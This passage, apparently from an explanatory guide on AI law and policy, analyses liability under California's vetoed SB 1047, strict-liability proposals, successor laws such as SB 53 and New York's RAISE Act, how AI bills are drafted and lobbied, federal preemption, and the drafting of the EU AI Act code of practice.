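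He also applied the but-for test to the model's existence, when negligence law applies it to the developer's carelessness. Suppose a developer skips a safety test that would have found nothing wrong, and someone then uses the model in an attack. The attack would have failed without the model, but it would have succeeded even if the developer had run the safety test, so skipping that test did not cause the harm. The final bill preserved this distinction by allowing large penalties against developers for "a violation that causes" death, injury or damage to property. In those cases, the Attorney General would have had to prove that the violation itself caused the harm.

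Two of the post's other statements are misreadings. The bill did not require the protocol to explain why critical harm was "not possible", and penalties did not depend on critical harm having occurred.

### Licence disclaimers and Section 230

Calvin told 80,000 Hours that many people in the AI industry thought existing tort law had nothing to do with them. His account shows that he encountered this view repeatedly, but he named no one and gave no figures, so we can't tell from it how common the view was.

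The first idea, that an open-source licence protects a developer from lawsuits by disclaiming liability, is wrong about people who never accepted the licence. The disclaimer is a contract term between the developer and whoever accepts the licence, and a contract can't limit the rights of anyone else. If someone who accepted the licence uses the model in an attack on a hospital, the disclaimer doesn't affect the patients' claims. Calvin was stating settled law on this point.

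A developer can still use a contract to shift the cost. A licence might require users to reimburse the developer for any damages it has to pay, which would leave the victim's claim intact. SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that waived liability for violations of the bill or shifted that liability to users in exchange for access.

The second idea, that Section 230 makes software companies generally immune, is wrong. This 1996 federal law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects a social network from most lawsuits over its users' posts. As Calvin put it, no rule of common law lets a defendant off because a computer caused the harm.

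It is harder to say whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers, because the law does not protect a company that helps create the information, and a model composes its answers itself. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the law, but his remark was not a ruling. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to sue a chatbot company for negligence and for a defective product. A developer that relies on Section 230 to protect its model's output is therefore taking a risk.

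### The case for strict liability

Under a duty of reasonable care, a developer that took such care owes no compensation, even if it causes a catastrophe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, regards this as SB 1047's main defect. In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), a commentary republished by the Institute for Law & AI, he argues that developers should pay for the harm their most advanced systems cause, however careful they were.

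His main reason is that nobody knows how to make these systems safe. To win a negligence case, the injured person usually has to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and can't do so if no one had thought of a better safety method at the time. Strict liability would remove this problem and encourage developers to look for methods that no court or agency has yet heard of.

Negligence and strict liability can lead a developer to buy the same existing safeguards. In the earlier example, a $4 million safeguard that averts $5 million in expected damages is worth buying under either rule. The rules differ in who bears the risk that remains. Suppose that after buying the safeguard, the developer expects to earn $8 million from the release, and a 2 percent chance of the $500 million harm remains, for an expected harm of $10 million. Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing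 for that harm, so it releases the model and other people bear the risk. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm, so it expects to lose $2 million on the release and holds the model back.

Weil uses this reasoning to answer the objection that strict liability would slow innovation. If a model does more good than harm, he argues, building it should still be profitable. But it may not be, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. If users and other companies gain another $20 million that the developer can't charge for, releasing the model would benefit society by $18 million, and strict liability would still stop it. His argument is convincing only where the developer captures most of the benefits or where the harm is much larger than the benefits, which he could fairly say is true of catastrophic risks.

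Calvin thought another advantage of liability after harm was that it would cost companies little if the feared risks turned out not to exist. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that precautions cost money even when nothing goes wrong. Calvin replied that the cost of complying with SB 1047 was quite small compared with that of training a model, having earlier put it at a single-digit percentage. For a model that costs $100 million to train, that is less than $10 million, though strict liability would add the cost of insurance and of accidents that no precaution could prevent.

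Weil also argues that existing law supports strict liability. Courts already impose it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. According to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by judges and scholars, the activity must pose a great and foreseeable danger to people or property "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors", and it must not be "one of common usage". Weil thinks training models with more than 10^26 FLOP meets both conditions.

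The words "all actors" are a serious problem for part of Weil's argument. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon is an actor who isn't exercising reasonable care. If the danger comes mainly from people like that, the activity may fail the first test. Weil's argument fits better when a model causes harm on its own, even though its developers were careful and its users meant well.

The second test is also less clear than Weil suggests. The Restatement's commentary counts electricity transmission as common usage because the wires reach most buildings, even if only one company runs them. A developer could make the same argument about a model that millions of people use, although Weil could answer that the dangerous activity is training the model.

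Strict liability also works badly if the developer can't pay. A $100 million safeguard that cuts the chance of a $50 billion catastrophe by one percentage point averts $500 million in expected harm, five times its cost. But a company worth $5 billion can't lose more than $5 billion, so the safeguard saves its owners only $50 million in expected losses. Financial reasons alone won't lead them to buy it, whatever the liability rule.

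Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would make developers convince a cautious insurer to cover a dangerous model before releasing it. He also proposes large punitive damages after smaller accidents that suggest a catastrophe was likely. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster and a 1 in 50 chance of a $10 million accident with the same cause. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer bear that risk in advance, a court would have to add $100 million ÷ 0.02, or $5 billion, to its award for the accident.

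That would be 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. SB 1047 moved away from Weil's proposal. Its final text allowed punitive damages under an existing section of the Civil Code that requires clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice, so a developer that was merely careless would not have paid them.

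### Suing before harm occurs

The threat of a lawsuit after a catastrophe gives a developer too little reason to prevent one if it could not pay the damages. The state's power to act before any harm occurred was therefore one of the most important parts of SB 1047, and readers disagreed about whether the August amendments had removed it.

The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, summarising a press report, wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only for injunctive relief (a court order to do or stop doing something) "after an event". Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. Some press reports also said that liability started at mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but a reader who had checked the bill disputed this on an online forum. Readers can settle the question by checking the list of remedies in the final text.

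| Remedy | Did the state have to show harm? |
|---|---|
| Penalty against a developer of up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, or 30 percent for later violations | Yes, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Penalties against operators of computing clusters and against auditors, starting at up to $50,000 | No |
| Penalties for breaking the whistleblower rules | No |
| Injunction | No |

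The state could therefore have sought an injunction against any violation of the bill before harm occurred. Consumer Watchdog's summary and the Brookings account both contradict the bill's text. The forum reader was right about the $500 million threshold, because any death, bodily harm or property damage caused by a violation could support a penalty. In the hospital example, one patient's death would have been enough, but only if the developer had caused it by breaking one of the bill's duties, most of which concerned the risk of critical harm.

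Calvin described the penalties correctly. He added that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so "the bar for an injunction is high". That is the usual rule between private parties, but the state may face a lower bar. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court made it easier for a public body to get an injunction when the law it is enforcing specifically provides for one. If the public body will probably win its case, the court presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

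The amendments also partly reversed which remedies required harm or an imminent threat. As the Assembly committee summarised the June text, damages and shutdown orders had this requirement, but penalties did not. The August amendments added it to penalties against developers and left it out of the list of other remedies.

The AI company Anthropic had asked for much of this change. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could seek large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and applying it to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic therefore feared that officials who had never built such models would write rules that were wrong.

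Under its alternative, companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide what was in it. The state could act before harm only if a company failed to adopt or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened and shortcomings in the protocol had "materially contributed" to it, the company would share liability. This wording rightly made liability depend on whether the company's failings, and not just its model, had contributed to the catastrophe.

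The legislature adopted part of the proposal. It limited the penalties, dropped the Frontier Model Division and made the quality of a developer's safety protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. But injunctions could still be used to enforce any part of the bill, as Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom on 21 August. The company called the power to seek them "a vector for overreach", though it judged that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs".

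Anthropic also argued in its July letter that sceptics of catastrophic risk should like deterrence, because they could choose not to prepare for dangers they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". The best argument against Anthropic's plan is that most of the people in peril would be outside the company, and a bankrupt developer could not compensate them. Brookings concluded that the change Anthropic requested "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. That is fair about the penalties, but Brookings overlooked the injunctions, which would have been the state's main way of stopping a careless release.

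### Liability bills since SB 1047

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, left out the rule on catastrophic harm. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation even if no one has been hurt. Anthropic endorsed the bill, praising it for using disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates". The bill is close to the first half of the company's 2024 proposal but omits the second, liability for a catastrophe that a poor protocol helped to cause. Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that disclosure alone would leave companies with weak plans facing only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval".

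Ordinary negligence law still applies, and another California bill of 2025, AB 316, removed one possible defence. It prohibits defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused harm" (California Legislature, 2025). The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety sponsored the bill, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce. The Assembly passed it by 70 votes to 1, Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it has applied since January 2026.

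AB 316 only stops a developer from treating its model as a separate wrongdoer, as it might treat a human criminal. It does not impose strict liability, because a person who sues still has to prove a breach of duty and causation, and the developer can still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In its comments on the bill, the California Legislature gave the standard argument for negligence, that companies facing possible liability will invest in testing and monitoring.

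Two federal bills from 2025 show how far apart legislators remain on developers' liability. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers who publish specified information about their models from some lawsuits over professionals' use of AI, such as a doctor's reliance on a diagnostic tool. A researcher asked to comment on either bill could start by working out which of the four elements the patient's family in the hospital example would still have to prove.

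## Drafting a bill and taking it through a legislature

A researcher can help write a sound definition or liability rule that never becomes law. SB 1047 began with a senator who wanted a law but had no detailed text. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a detailed text and was still looking for members of Congress to take it up when the group closed in 2025.

### From an intent bill to SB 1047

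Senator Wiener became interested in catastrophic risk from AI through conversations in San Francisco. One of the people who explained the subject to him had not known before then that states have senators. In September 2023 he introduced SB 294, an intent bill, which describes what a legislator wants a later law to do but imposes no duties. Nathan Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener then looked for organisations to help him turn it into full legislation.

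Three organisations sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit directed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, supplied technical knowledge through its new lobbying arm, the Action Fund, where Calvin worked as a lawyer. Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic group, apparently contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. The third, Encode Justice, was a youth organisation that campaigned on AI. Calvin said the sponsors put "technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions, and that Wiener was more involved in the details than many legislators are. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024.

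### Who wrote the text

Pirate Wires, a technology news outlet critical of the bill, reported in July 2024 that the Action Fund had written it "in all but name". Pirate Wires' later article, *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, named Hendrycks himself as a drafter. Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts* (2024) called him "one of the chief backers", which is a claim about support, not drafting. Calvin said the Action Fund provided "technical advising" while Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on what went in.

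Calvin's account and the claim about the Action Fund could both be true, because an outside group can write most of a bill's words without controlling the bill. Sponsors of California bills often supply the first draft, but the legislator decides what to keep, and lawyers in the state's Office of Legislative Counsel put the text into legal form.

There is less evidence that Hendrycks himself helped draft the bill. Pirate Wires pointed out in July that he had posted a detailed defence of it soon after its introduction and had testified for it before a judiciary committee on 2 July. This shows that he knew the text well and campaigned for it, but the article cited no draft, email or witness connecting him with a particular clause. It is documented that the Action Fund sponsored the bill and that Calvin and others there worked on its content.

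Other people also rewrote much of the text. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) lists analyses by three Senate committees before the bill reached the Assembly, where committee staff replaced many of its definitions. Any claim that someone drafted SB 1047 therefore needs to specify which version.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

On 16 July 2024, Gray Swan, an AI safety tools company that Hendrycks co-founded, announced its public launch. The next day, Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a market that his own bill, SB 1047, would create by requiring outside audits and safety testing.

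Hendrycks replied that the bill's audits resembled those of an accounting firm, in that an auditor would check whether a developer had done what it claimed, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend to offer such audits and that, as an adviser, he took no part in such work. Pirate Wires answered that a developer would still need test results to show its auditor, and that Gray Swan could sell the tools that produced them. It also noted that Gray Swan's website described Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor".

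That answer was good, since the bill required testing from the start. The charge about audits is weaker. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill provided only for optional accreditation of auditors until the committee's amendments in June made audits mandatory from 2028. The sponsors may have encouraged that change, but the committee presented it as its own.

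Timing was a better ground for complaint, because Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly when Hendrycks testified on 2 July, and people who heard him could not have learned of his interest from the company's announcements. He later gave up his equity, which one supporter valued at about $20 million. This removed most of his financial motive, but it came too late to affect what his audience knew when he testified. The venture capitalists who opposed the bill kept their much larger stakes in AI companies.

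Pirate Wires also had to correct its article, which had first reported that the Frontier Model Division would designate the auditors. The committee's June text gave the Division power to accredit them, but by August, according to Calvin's overview of the amendments, the Division could only issue guidance that auditors were free to ignore. A reporter using a text a few weeks old could easily have made this mistake.

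### Committee amendments

In California, a committee often makes its approval of a bill depend on amendments that its own staff have written. The June analysis by the Assembly committee, titled "as proposed to be amended", ended with a complete replacement text.

Some of the changes fixed drafting problems. The bill exempted "derivative" models from most of its requirements and counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The definition of a developer also excluded "a computing cluster", which left it unclear whether a company that bought a cluster to train its own model was still a developer. The bill said that developers "shall" refrain from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. Staff used a dictionary definition of "refrain" to conclude, less convincingly, that this arguably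 required developers only to try. A court would probably have read it as a ban, but the committee's plain prohibition removed the doubt.

An opponent's criticism can also make a bill stricter. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody could use the limited duty exemption, because developers had to rule out dangerous capabilities before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed and deleted the exemption.

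The committee also recorded Wiener's promises to keep working on the bill's enforcement, its whistleblower rules, the board overseeing the Division and the exclusion for public information, and to move CalCompute into the state's university system. Several of the August amendments carried out these promises. For instance, they expanded the board from five members to nine and moved CalCompute to the University of California. The August package was therefore not entirely a concession to industry.

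### Cost review and the August amendments

In the Assembly, a bill that would cost the state $150,000 or more a year normally goes to the Appropriations Committee's suspense file. The committee then decides on hundreds of bills in one rapid hearing, without testimony. It may announce amendments to the bills it releases, and it can block a bill even if supporters have won every argument about policy.

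Committee staff estimated that SB 1047 would cost up to $10 million a year, and possibly more depending on how many people the state had to hire, according to California Insider's *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats Up AI Debate*. CalChamber reported in early August that the bill had gone to the suspense file. It left the file on 15 August with amendments that removed the Frontier Model Division.

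Anthropic had asked for the Division, the new regulator, to be removed, but Calvin told 80,000 Hours that it was also cut to save money because California had a very large budget deficit. He also thought there were "some fair points" in the worry that a state agency could not attract enough technical talent. A researcher designing the Division would have needed to answer the cost estimate as well as the objections about safety.

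The bill had required developers to send their full safety protocols and audit reports to the Division. Because the amendments removed the Division, they instead required developers to publish these documents, with redactions, and to send them to the Attorney General. Publication later became the main duty in SB 53.

Calvin's overview also lists smaller corrections. The amendments removed a requirement that developers specify their tests before training, because testing often changes as engineers learn about a model. They also dropped a duty on developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices. That duty had little to do with catastrophic harm and had worried both start-ups and large companies.

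### The governor's veto

A California governor can veto a bill for any reason. The governor must state objections, but no court reviews their merits, and the governor cannot return the bill with proposed amendments. Lobbying therefore continues after the final vote. Members of California's delegation in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had publicly opposed SB 1047 before it reached that stage.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be "equally or even more dangerous", and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied the same standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

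These descriptions of the bill were accurate. Its duties depended on the model, not on how it was used. Calvin had called it a fair objection that some dangerous models would fall outside the thresholds. He answered that if someone could build a dangerous model for $10,000, no California liability law would stop it from spreading, so the state should regulate where it could change behaviour.

However, meeting the two objections would have required different changes to the bill, each with its own problem. Covering small models would have regulated the start-ups and academics whom the bill's critics wanted to protect, while regulating by use would have done little to stop a terrorist, who would not comply. Newsom also asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI without saying what analysis would be enough, so the drafters could not meet his request by changing the bill's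 wording.

Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, later cited pressure from the congressional delegation as an example of federal politicians indirectly overruling a state. Many supporters instead blamed technology investors close to the governor. The veto message contains only the reasons Newsom chose to give, so it does not show which of these influences mattered.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

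The Center for AI Policy started in 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In its founding announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, the group said it would turn policy ideas into "concrete legislative text" while many others were still developing ideas. In April 2024 it published a model bill, a complete text that any legislator may adopt.

The bill would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into tiers. Developers of "high-concern" systems would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the model's weights and deployment. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *RTFB*, went through the bill clause by clause and was impressed by how much it covered. But he objected that officials would score each application, partly on the applicant's reputation, and that meeting a fixed set of requirements would not guarantee a permit. A company could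 spend heavily on a system without knowing whether officials would allow its release.

Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it required the government's permission before speech. Mowshowitz replied that libertarian critics say this sort of thing about nearly every bill, which may be true but doesn't answer the legal point. Some US courts have treated computer source code as protected speech, but courts haven't settled whether the same protection covers model weights. Duffield was therefore predicting how courts would rule, and he was far too certain.

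The second edition, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), based permits on audits by private firms. Green-Lowe said the change was meant to appeal to Republicans by relying less on bureaucracy. The government office could still block a release if it found an audit inadequate. Groups that suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could sue.

Green-Lowe urged researchers in 2025 to write bills themselves. A useful bill can be three pages long, he argued, and inexpensive textbooks teach the style. Congress's Office of the Legislative Counsel corrects the form. His better argument was that drafting forces a writer to decide who does what. Congressional staff kept asking which Cabinet department would run the office his group proposed. The obvious place for it was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which already worked on AI safety. But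 NIST is not a regulator, and its employees told the group that they did not want to enforce anything, which a literature review would probably not have revealed. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and a bill from Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same thing in December 2024.

One commenter objected that most ideas should never reach the drafting stage, because policies differ enormously in value, some are harmful, and a good process discards many of them early. The commenter thought only a few of the eleven undrafted ideas Green-Lowe had listed were clearly good. Green-Lowe accepted that people should propose five or ten times as many policies as they draft, but he opposed spending five or ten times as much time on proposing as on drafting. The two positions are compatible, and the NIST episode supports both, because trying to draft an idea is a good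 way to find out that part of it won't work.

Another dispute was over how much a statute should leave to agency rules. A critic said the model bill read like a regulation because it fixed technical definitions that would soon go out of date. Green-Lowe pointed to a section that expressly let the new agency change the technical thresholds, so the critic had misread the bill if they meant that it lacked this power. The critic then argued that the methods of control, such as permits, might also become obsolete, and that letting the agency adjust numbers would not fix this.

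The critic preferred broad wording that officials could fill in later. That has become riskier since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency is safer with a clause that expressly lets it update a number. If the whole method needs replacing, the legislature should usually do it.

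By May 2025 the group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe said three offices had accepted its edits to their own bills, but he would not name them, citing Washington custom, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed. The group needed about $1.6 million a year, had $150,000 left, and soon closed. A former employee later attributed the closure partly to the group's own mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, and partly to donors who preferred research to advocacy. The closure is weak evidence about the value of drafting, since Congress passed very little AI legislation in those two years.

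### What tax law lets charities do

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the US tax code. Such a group may lobby without limit for its public purpose, but gifts to it are not tax-deductible. Gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity are deductible, and in return the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose political candidates.

Calvin said the Center for AI Safety, a 501(c)(3), had created its Action Fund partly for direct policy work that such charities "aren't able to do". This is sensible planning for a long campaign but too strong as a statement of law. A charity may lobby as long as this is not a "substantial part" of its activities. Because that test is vague, most charities can instead choose a spending limit under section 501(h):

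| Part of the charity's annual spending | Share it may spend on lobbying |
|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20 percent |
| Next $500,000 | 15 percent |
| Next $500,000 | 10 percent |
| The rest | 5 percent, up to a total of $1 million |

As a charity with a budget of $1.6 million, the Center for AI Policy could have spent up to $230,000 on lobbying ($100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $5,000). No more than a quarter of that could have gone on urging the public to contact legislators. The full $230,000 might have paid for one or two lobbyists, but not for an organisation devoted to passing a bill. Private foundations face stricter rules, which is one reason 501(c)(4) groups find it hard to raise money.

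Under these rules, a charity lobbies when it communicates with legislators or their staff about specific legislation and takes a view on it. Specific legislation includes a proposal that has not been introduced, so sending a congressional office a model bill and asking it to adopt the bill is lobbying. Technical advice is exempt if a committee asks for it in writing, but a request from a single legislator is not enough. Informal help for Wiener's office would therefore not have been exempt.

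The exception most useful to researchers is for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". A study can count as nonpartisan and still argue for a position if it sets out the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. Its authors must make it available to more than one side of the debate, and must not directly urge readers to take action, such as calling their senators.

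Green-Lowe advised researchers at charities to avoid endorsing a pending bill but to say plainly which kind of policy works better. The tax rule is somewhat less strict, since a study that meets certain conditions may take a view on a particular bill. Researchers don't need to fill a paper with "maybe" and "could" to protect their employer's tax status.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend rules for the largest models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, was one of the group's leaders. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, at first only to declare an intent to legislate on the most advanced models. At the end of February he added two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. He added duties for developers that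 summer, after the experts had reported. His office could then present the bill as enacting the recommendations of the governor's own working group, which made a second veto harder to justify.

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, sponsored SB 53 with a new group, the Secure AI Project. Calvin had moved to Encode and worked on the bill there.

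Committees changed SB 53 too. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue test to protect small companies. It also required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model, but didn't require them to have that ability. In August the California Legislature's appropriations analysis still described "reporting and auditing requirements", but the bill no longer required audits by the final vote. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

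Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In New York, a bill's sponsors are the legislators who carry it. Like SB 1047, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's governor, unlike California's, can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025, and the legislature passed the amendments in 2026. These removed the prohibition, brought most of the text close to SB 53, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The June 2025 text never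 took effect, so quoting it today misdescribes the law.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
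| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Position in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Both laws are much weaker than SB 1047. Supporters of the 2024 bill can reasonably say that their campaign prepared the way for these laws, and opponents that legislators dropped the parts they had objected to most. Outside audits returned in another form in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent auditing of AI systems.

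### Federal preemption

Congress could undo much of this work, because under the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption, and it was Green-Lowe's main reason for working in Washington instead of the states.

A federal statute may preempt state laws expressly, by naming what it overrides. It may also do so by implication, if a company could not obey both laws, if the state law would obstruct Congress's goals, or if federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state ones. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

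The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal draft, is a newer attempt at preemption. It cannot override any law until both houses pass it and the president signs it, or Congress enacts it over a veto. The effect of any such act would depend on a few words in its preemption clause. The clauses below are illustrations, not quotations from the draft.

| What the clause overrides | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Ordinary negligence claims |
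|---|---|---|
| State laws regulating how companies develop frontier models | Overridden | Probably survive |
| Any state law "relating to" AI models | Overridden | Open to dispute |
| State laws that conflict with a federal safety standard | Survive where a developer can meet both and the state law does not obstruct the federal one | Usually survive |

The phrase "relating to" is broader than it looks. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state rules "relating to" air fares stopped states from using their general consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements. Drafters often add a savings clause that preserves lawsuits for injury, but it may not protect every claim. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court rejected a negligence claim over a missing airbag despite a savings clause, because the claim obstructed a federal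 plan to introduce airbags gradually.

A reader should also check what federal duty, if any, would replace the state ones. A federal statute that overrides SB 53 but requires safety frameworks nationally would move the duty to another regulator, while one that only overrides state laws would leave developers with no such duty.

An executive order can't preempt a state law by itself. It directs federal agencies, and it needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws, in which he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, told other agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome laws, and asked for a proposal that Congress could enact. A developer covered by California's SB 53 would still violate it if it stopped publishing its safety framework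 because of the order.

The order can still affect state laws. An agency may preempt state law through a rule if Congress has given it the power to make that rule. A state may also repeal a law to keep its federal funding, although the federal government can attach only conditions that Congress has authorised. The task force may also persuade a judge that a state law is unconstitutional. It is likely to argue that California is regulating business in other states, but that argument became harder to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, most of which were raised in other states.

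Wiener had justified SB 1047 by arguing that an executive order is easier to undo than a statute. "Any executive order can be changed by any president", he told Semafor in June 2024, when federal reporting duties for AI developers came from an order by President Joe Biden. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A later president could revoke Trump's order against state AI laws just as quickly, but only Congress could repeal a preemption statute.

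## Writing a code of practice under the EU AI Act

In Europe, AI researchers did their most important legal drafting after the AI Act had passed. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but says little about how. Thirteen independent experts, most of them from technical fields, wrote the code of practice that fills in the details. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

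### The task in Article 56

Article 53 of the Act sets out duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Article 56 provides for codes that explain how to meet these duties. Under that provision, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, a code must cover how providers keep their documentation up to date, how detailed their summaries of training data should be, which systemic risks exist, and how to assess and manage those risks in proportion to their severity and probability.

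A code can't add duties to the Act. No provider has to sign one, and a provider that doesn't sign has to do only what Articles 53 and 55 require. But Article 56 calls for codes that cover "at least" those obligations, which leaves room for signatories to promise more. *The AI Act’s GPAI Code*, a legal commentary from a research group in Grenoble, recommends using codes in this way. It also warns that companies have no reason to promise extra safeguards if the regulator enforces the promises as strictly as the law.

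Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes of practice for general-purpose models. The codes entered the Act in the final negotiations, apparently because France, Germany and Italy had argued in November 2023 for "mandatory self-regulation" instead of binding rules. Those negotiations left no public record, so nobody can look up what the negotiators meant by the vaguer parts of Article 56.

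The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, the day the duties began to apply, the Commission could write common rules itself, so companies that disliked the idea of a code still had a reason to help write it.

### The chairs

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, divided the work among four groups. It chose each group's chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had applied, and did not pay them.

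| Subject | Chairs and vice-chairs | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Nuria Oliver, Rishi Bommasani | Computer science |
| Copyright | Alexander Peukert, Céline Castets-Renard | Law |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risk | Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl | Biomedical AI, AI governance, systems design |
| Technical measures against systemic risk | Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar | Computer science, AI policy |
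| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung | Politics, computer science, AI governance |

Transparency and copyright began as one working group, led by Oliver and Peukert. ELLIS Alicante's *Europe gathers global experts to draft ‘Code of Practice’ for AI* (2024) introduced Oliver as an AI researcher and Peukert as a copyright law specialist. By the third draft, transparency and copyright had become separate documents in quite different styles. The transparency document contained a form for companies to fill in, while two law professors wrote the copyright rules in dense legal prose. The three groups on systemic risk merged their work into a single Safety and Security chapter with diagrams and a glossary. None of the nine people who wrote it was a lawyer, although Commission staff gave the chairs legal advice.

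Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reports that three members of the European Parliament had questioned the timing of the selection and the international expertise of the people leading the groups. Most of the thirteen in fact worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford and the University of Montréal.

Each chair also signed a declaration that forbids them to reveal details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, so their public reflections are fairly general. In a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints above the final text, the safety chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but gave no examples. Readers have to compare the successive drafts to work out where the law constrained the chairs.

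### Three drafts in nine months

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that a public consultation in the summer of 2024 drew more than 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics, joined the opening meeting online on 30 September. National governments sent representatives, and public bodies from outside the EU could observe.

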